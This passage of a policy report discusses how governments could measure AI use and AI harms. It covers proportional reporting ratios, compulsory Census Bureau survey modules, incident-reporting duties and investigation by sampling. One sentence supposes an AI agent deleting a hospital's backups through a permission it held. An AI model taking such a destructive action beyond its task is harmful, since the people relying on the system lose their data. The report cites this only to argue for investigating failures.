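The method is more trustworthy when cases reach the two lists for unrelated reasons, as with a hospital's admission records and a company's crash reports. A third list would let analysts test whether any two lists overlap more than chance would predict. Adding lists does not help with harms that no one has linked to AI, such as the wrongful refusals in the letting agent's files, because those cases have no chance of appearing on any list.

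### Ratios that need no count of users

Drug regulators often lack exposure data too, because they don't know how many people have taken a drug. They instead compare how often each type of harm appears among one drug's reports and among reports for other drugs. The simplest such comparison, the proportional reporting ratio, is the share of one product's reports that concern a given harm, divided by the same share among all other products' reports. An analyst could calculate it for chatbots from any database that names the product and the type of harm.

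| | Self-harm reports | All reports | Self-harm share | Users | Self-harm reports per million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | 30 | 200 | 15% | 10 million | 3 |
| Other chatbots | 100 | 2,000 | 5% | 10 million | 10 |

The ratio in this invented example is 15 ÷ 5, or 3. Drug-safety analysts commonly treat a ratio of 2 or more, based on at least three cases, as a signal worth investigating. The calculation uses only the first two columns of numbers, so the analyst can do it without knowing how many people use each chatbot. It also cancels some under-reporting. If people report chatbot X's failures half as often as its rivals', whatever the type of harm, both numbers in its row halve and its share stays at 15 per cent.

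But the ratio does not measure risk. In the table, chatbot X has less than a third as many self-harm reports per user as its rivals. Its ratio is high because its users report few other problems. A ministry that ranked chatbots by this ratio would rank X as the riskiest, although its users may be the safest.

The ratio also changes when reports of other harms change. If fraudsters began using chatbot X and the database added 400 reports of scams, self-harm would fall to 30 of 600 reports, or 5 per cent. The ratio would drop to 1 and the signal would disappear, though the number of people harming themselves had not changed. Publicity about a self-harm lawsuit against chatbot X would raise its ratio.

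These weaknesses matter less if the regulator uses the ratio only to decide which company to question first. The company can then provide data missing from the database, such as how many people use the chatbot and how often it gives a dangerous answer.

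## Which measurement choices would reduce the error most?

Statistical corrections often fail because nobody collected the data they need, such as how often people use a chatbot or whether the firms that ignored a survey use AI. Governments could collect much of this data. A change in measurement is worth making if it removes a large error at a reasonable cost and that error affects a decision.

Some errors in adoption figures would not change any decision. A legislator who would regulate if adoption were above 10 per cent does not need to know whether the true rate was 13 or 25 per cent when the Census Bureau's estimate was 18.

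The choice of denominator can reverse a decision. OpenAI's content moderation grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 but fell by about an eighth per ChatGPT message. Over roughly the same period, the BTOS rate of AI use, under its old wording, rose from about 6 to 10 per cent. An official who divided by that rate would conclude that harm per use had tripled. The survey covers American firms, not everyone who sends ChatGPT messages, but an official without message counts might have nothing better.

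In the table, "measured" means someone has observed the effect in real data, and "judged" means the estimate comes from reasoning or an invented example.

| Change, in order of priority | Error it addresses | Measured or judged | Cost | Decision it could alter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exposure figures from suppliers and deployers | Harm per use appears to triple or to fall by an eighth | Measured for one company, judged for others | Low where logs exist | Whether a risk needs urgent action |
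| 2. Duty to report severe harms, with a confidential channel for near misses | Visible harms outnumber equally common hidden ones 300 to 1; a duty cuts this to 50 to 1 | Judged for AI; heavy under-reporting measured for drugs | 19,208 hours a year for the US crash order | Which harms get staff and money |
| 3. Short compulsory AI module in an existing survey | 9 points in Norway's innovation survey | Measured for innovation, judged for AI | About 18,500 hours a year | Which sectors and uses to regulate |
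| 4. Firm-weighted and employment-weighted rates, with response rates | 14 points | Measured | Almost none | Size thresholds in a law |
| 5. Stable wording, with an overlap when it changes | 7 points | Measured | Two forms for 12 weeks | Whether growth is real |
| 6. Follow-up of a random sample of non-respondents | About half of an 11-point error | Judged | A few hundred calls | Whether a figure describes a whole industry |
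| 7. Common identifiers for systems, deployers and incidents | 77 database entries for three cases | Measured for duplicates, judged otherwise | A new register | Which supplier to question |

Reporting duties rank above the compulsory survey because uneven reporting can distort a comparison of risks far more than uneven survey response can.

### Counting uses

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) proposed that governments track the deployment of AI for economically important tasks and monitor concrete cases of harm nationally. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop later listed figures that a government could request, in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, including the total volume of requests a model handles, the volume by industry and region, and the purpose of the requests, such as screening CVs or giving therapy. A government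 could also ask how far an application lets the model use tools such as a web browser, which would help officials judge how independently the model can act.

Suppliers can provide only part of the usage data. A company that hosts a model can count requests, but a recruiter may paste one CV into a request or 50, so the recruiter has to say how many applicants the system screened. Supplier totals also exclude firms that download a model and run it on their own computers. Stein and colleagues expect these hosts to be too small and scattered for a government to collect their data at scale.

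A purely voluntary request would reintroduce selection bias, since the companies on the best terms with the government might supply the most data. In Britain, the Digital Economy Act 2017 already lets the ONS require businesses to submit specific data through surveys. The ONS also receives aggregated data from payment companies, and Stein and colleagues suggest a similar regular feed for AI use.

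A sensible place to start is where incident reporting is already compulsory. If each of the 106 companies covered by the American crash-reporting order spent two hours a month reporting its mileage, the extra work would total about 2,500 hours a year, or 13 per cent of the order's present reporting burden. The public could then check a robotaxi company's claim that its crash rate per mile is falling. Makers of driver-assistance systems would find mileage harder to report, because some of their cars send little data back.

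### Counting harms

Governments need fuller reports of harm as well as better exposure figures. Better exposure figures cannot correct an inaccurate count of harms, as the invented comparison between vehicles and applicant-screening software showed.

Mandatory reporting works best when it is triggered by an event that a company can recognise without having to settle who was to blame. The crash order covers any crash in which the automated system was on shortly beforehand, whatever the cause. A similar rule might require hospitals to report every unexpected death of a patient whom triage software had ranked in the previous 24 hours. Many of those deaths would have nothing to do with the software, but investigators could compare them with deaths at hospitals that do not use it. Near misses would still need a confidential reporting channel.

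Congress has considered narrower measures. The AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, a 2024 House bill, would have required NIST to study the need for voluntary incident reports, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would make large companies report to the Department of Labor any layoffs caused by AI. Companies' answers on New York's layoff notices suggest it might produce few reports. Neither bill would give the government data on how often people use AI systems.

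### A compulsory module

The Census Bureau is running three compulsory business surveys in 2026, according to a notice relayed by Census State Data Centers (2026). The Annual Business Survey looks best suited to questions about AI, because it already covers innovation and emerging technologies and the Bureau can rotate topics on and off it. The Bureau says the survey samples 230,000 organisations and takes an hour and 17 minutes on average to complete. About 222,000 of these are businesses with employees and the rest are non-profits, according to PolicyRisk's *Census Bureau Tweaks Its Annual Survey of American Businesses* (2025).

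Five more minutes of questions for each business would add about 18,500 hours a year, or 6 per cent. A better national rate of AI use would change few decisions on its own, so the questions should also cover whether any system helps make decisions about job applicants, customers or patients, roughly how many people it was used on in the past year, and who supplied it.

The module could also measure the bias in the BTOS. The BTOS sample includes about 1.2 million of the 5.8 million employer businesses counted in the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement B* (2024). If the Bureau drew the two samples independently, about 46,000 businesses would be in both, and roughly 40,000 of those would not answer the voluntary survey. Their compulsory answers would show whether they use AI more or less than the firms that respond. The Bureau could then estimate the ratio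 of response rates in the odds formula and use it to correct every fortnightly reading. Companies with several tax numbers would be hard to match, but the Bureau already uses a file from the Annual Business Survey to clean the BTOS list.

So far the Bureau has concentrated on the voluntary survey. In a notice dated 9 September 2026, it asked for comments on a revision. According to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026), the Bureau wants to repeat its long AI supplement and move three questions into the regular form, where only firms that report using AI would see them. The questions cover generative AI, AI's effect on the total number of employees, and its effect on new employees. The comment period ended in early October, and the decision belongs to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which approves federal questionnaires.

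The revision would give economists more detail about the AI users who answer, but no information about the firms that do not respond. In 2024 the Bureau expected at least 30 per cent of businesses to respond, about twice the share that later answered the AI questions. Its methods for raising the response rate, such as a form that works on a phone, make answering easier for both users and non-users of AI, so they may not change the ratio between the two groups.

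The other American proposal is to measure AI spending. The Foundation for American Innovation asked the Bureau to record it in the compulsory Annual Integrated Economic Survey. The foundation suggested pilot questions in 2026 that would separate tools for staff from customer-facing tools and count spending on agents, with permanent questions in 2027. Its comment is in the official record as *Attachment L*, but the Bureau does not appear to have taken up the idea. PolicyRisk's *Census Bureau Refreshes Business Money Quiz for 2026 Efficiency* (2026) lists the changes for this year's survey, and none concerns AI. The changes it reports for 2027 include a count of telemedicine visits but no AI item.

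The Census Bureau's *Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2026) raises the number of businesses surveyed from 305,340 to 358,750 and the total response time to 807,188 hours. Adding one line on AI spending would increase that time by about 1.5 per cent if it took each business two minutes to fill in.

The Annual Business Survey is the nearer opportunity. On 22 October 2026, the Census Bureau opened a 60-day comment period on a further revision of the survey, according to Census State Data Centers, so anyone who wants an AI module can ask for one until late December.

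### Cheaper changes

The Bureau could publish firm-weighted and employment-weighted rates together in each release, averaging the employment-weighted rate over six rounds. This would take almost no extra work, since Bonney and colleagues have already calculated both. Publishing response rates is more urgent for Britain's financial regulators, who released their 2024 results without one, than for the Bureau, which already publishes its own.

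Asking the old and new questions during the same period would separate the effect of a wording change from a change in AI use. For 12 weeks, half the businesses in each BTOS round would get the old question and half the new one. With about 20,000 answers a round, the difference between the two halves would have a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, or 0.5 points after six rounds. The Bureau changed the question without such an overlap in November 2025, right after a government shutdown had stopped collection for six weeks. In October 2026, an overlap would have kept in use a term that the president had ordered agencies to replace, so a statistical office cannot always control its own wording.

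Comparable surveys across countries are further off. The St. Louis Fed wants the American and European surveys to converge but concedes that coordination is "easier said than done". An American module could start by copying Eurostat's list of eight technologies. Some firms would answer both the list and the general BTOS question, so the Census Bureau could count how many say no to the general question but tick an item on the list.

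Following up a random sample of firms that don't respond matters most where no compulsory survey exists. The FCA could draw 200 firms at random from its register and have supervisors phone those that had ignored its questionnaire. If all 200 answered, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, but the result would describe the industry better than 196 volunteers do. Large firms would need a separate sample, since 200 random firms might include no major bank.

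Common identifiers come last because they are useful only once other records include them. CSET points out that the three public databases of AI harms classify incidents differently, which makes comparison difficult. A shared number for each incident would let analysts remove duplicates and compare lists, and a number for each product would show when, for example, 400 small brokers use the same faulty tool. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes a government register in which developers describe each model in a few sentences. This would keep the burden low, but the register would name the underlying model rather than the tenant-screening product that a letting agent bought.

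### Objections to compulsion

Small firms have the strongest objection to the module, because they have no staff to fill in forms, but only about one employer business in 26 receives the Annual Business Survey in a year. The module would take 18,500 hours, about a seventh of the 132,500 that the Census Bureau estimated for the BTOS in 2025. The Bureau could also send the module to only a fifth of the sample, which would cut the work to about 3,700 hours. The national rate would still have a margin of error of less than a percentage point, but there would be too few answers to estimate rates for small industries.

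Suppliers can fairly object that their sales by industry are a trade secret. Stein and colleagues accept that such figures may reveal gaps in the market to competitors, but add that some openness could encourage competition. Publishing only totals does not always protect suppliers, because if two companies supply nearly all the AI in one industry, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. Broad ranges would hide more, and officials could still see whether an industry handles 10 million requests a year or 10 billion.

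Definitions of AI become outdated quickly. The first BTOS question was used for about two years and the second for eleven months. Testing new wording need not take long. According to the Census Bureau's *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub* (2025), OMB approved the latest AI supplement in May 2025 on condition that the Bureau finish testing the questions, and collection began that November. Asking what a system does is better still, because a question like "Does any software score or rank your job applicants?" means the same thing whatever the government calls the software. This approach would not help with questions about spending on AI.

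Firms may also answer compulsory questions carelessly. Suppose that 18 per cent of firms use AI and that nine in ten answer only because the law requires it. If one in ten of these reluctant firms ticks "no" without reading the question, the survey's estimate will be 16.4 per cent. About three in ten would have to do this to lower the estimate to 13 per cent. The Bureau could check by phoning a few hundred firms that said no.

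### Would investigations help more?

Some safety specialists would spend the money on investigating individual failures instead. CSET recommends an independent agency to find the causes of serious AI incidents, modelled on the boards that investigate transport accidents. Stein and colleagues report that investigations by such boards have sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries. American investigators examining Ford's driver-assistance system found a gap in the company's crash data that a table of crash rates would not have revealed.

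For rare and severe harms, investigating individual cases helps more than estimating rates. Two or three cases are too few to estimate a useful rate, but investigating one may reveal a fault that exists in every copy of a system. If an agent deletes a hospital's backups, an engineer needs to know which permission allowed it, not how often agents delete backups nationally.

Investigation is a weaker guide to where a government should look. Investigators choose from the failures they hear about, which have passed through the same filters as the entries in a news-based database. They would examine robotaxi crashes but might never examine failures in tenant screening. A ministry also cannot use an investigation to decide whether to hire ten housing inspectors or a hundred.

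Investigators can avoid this problem by picking some cases at random. Suppose a housing regulator drew 50 letting agents by lot and checked 200 refusals at each. If one refusal in 100 was wrong, it would find about 100 wrongful refusals, compared with the eight that reached the invented database in a year. It could also estimate the rate of wrongful refusals without relying on complaints. The regulator would first need to require agents to keep applications and the software's scores, because it could not check the refusals without them.
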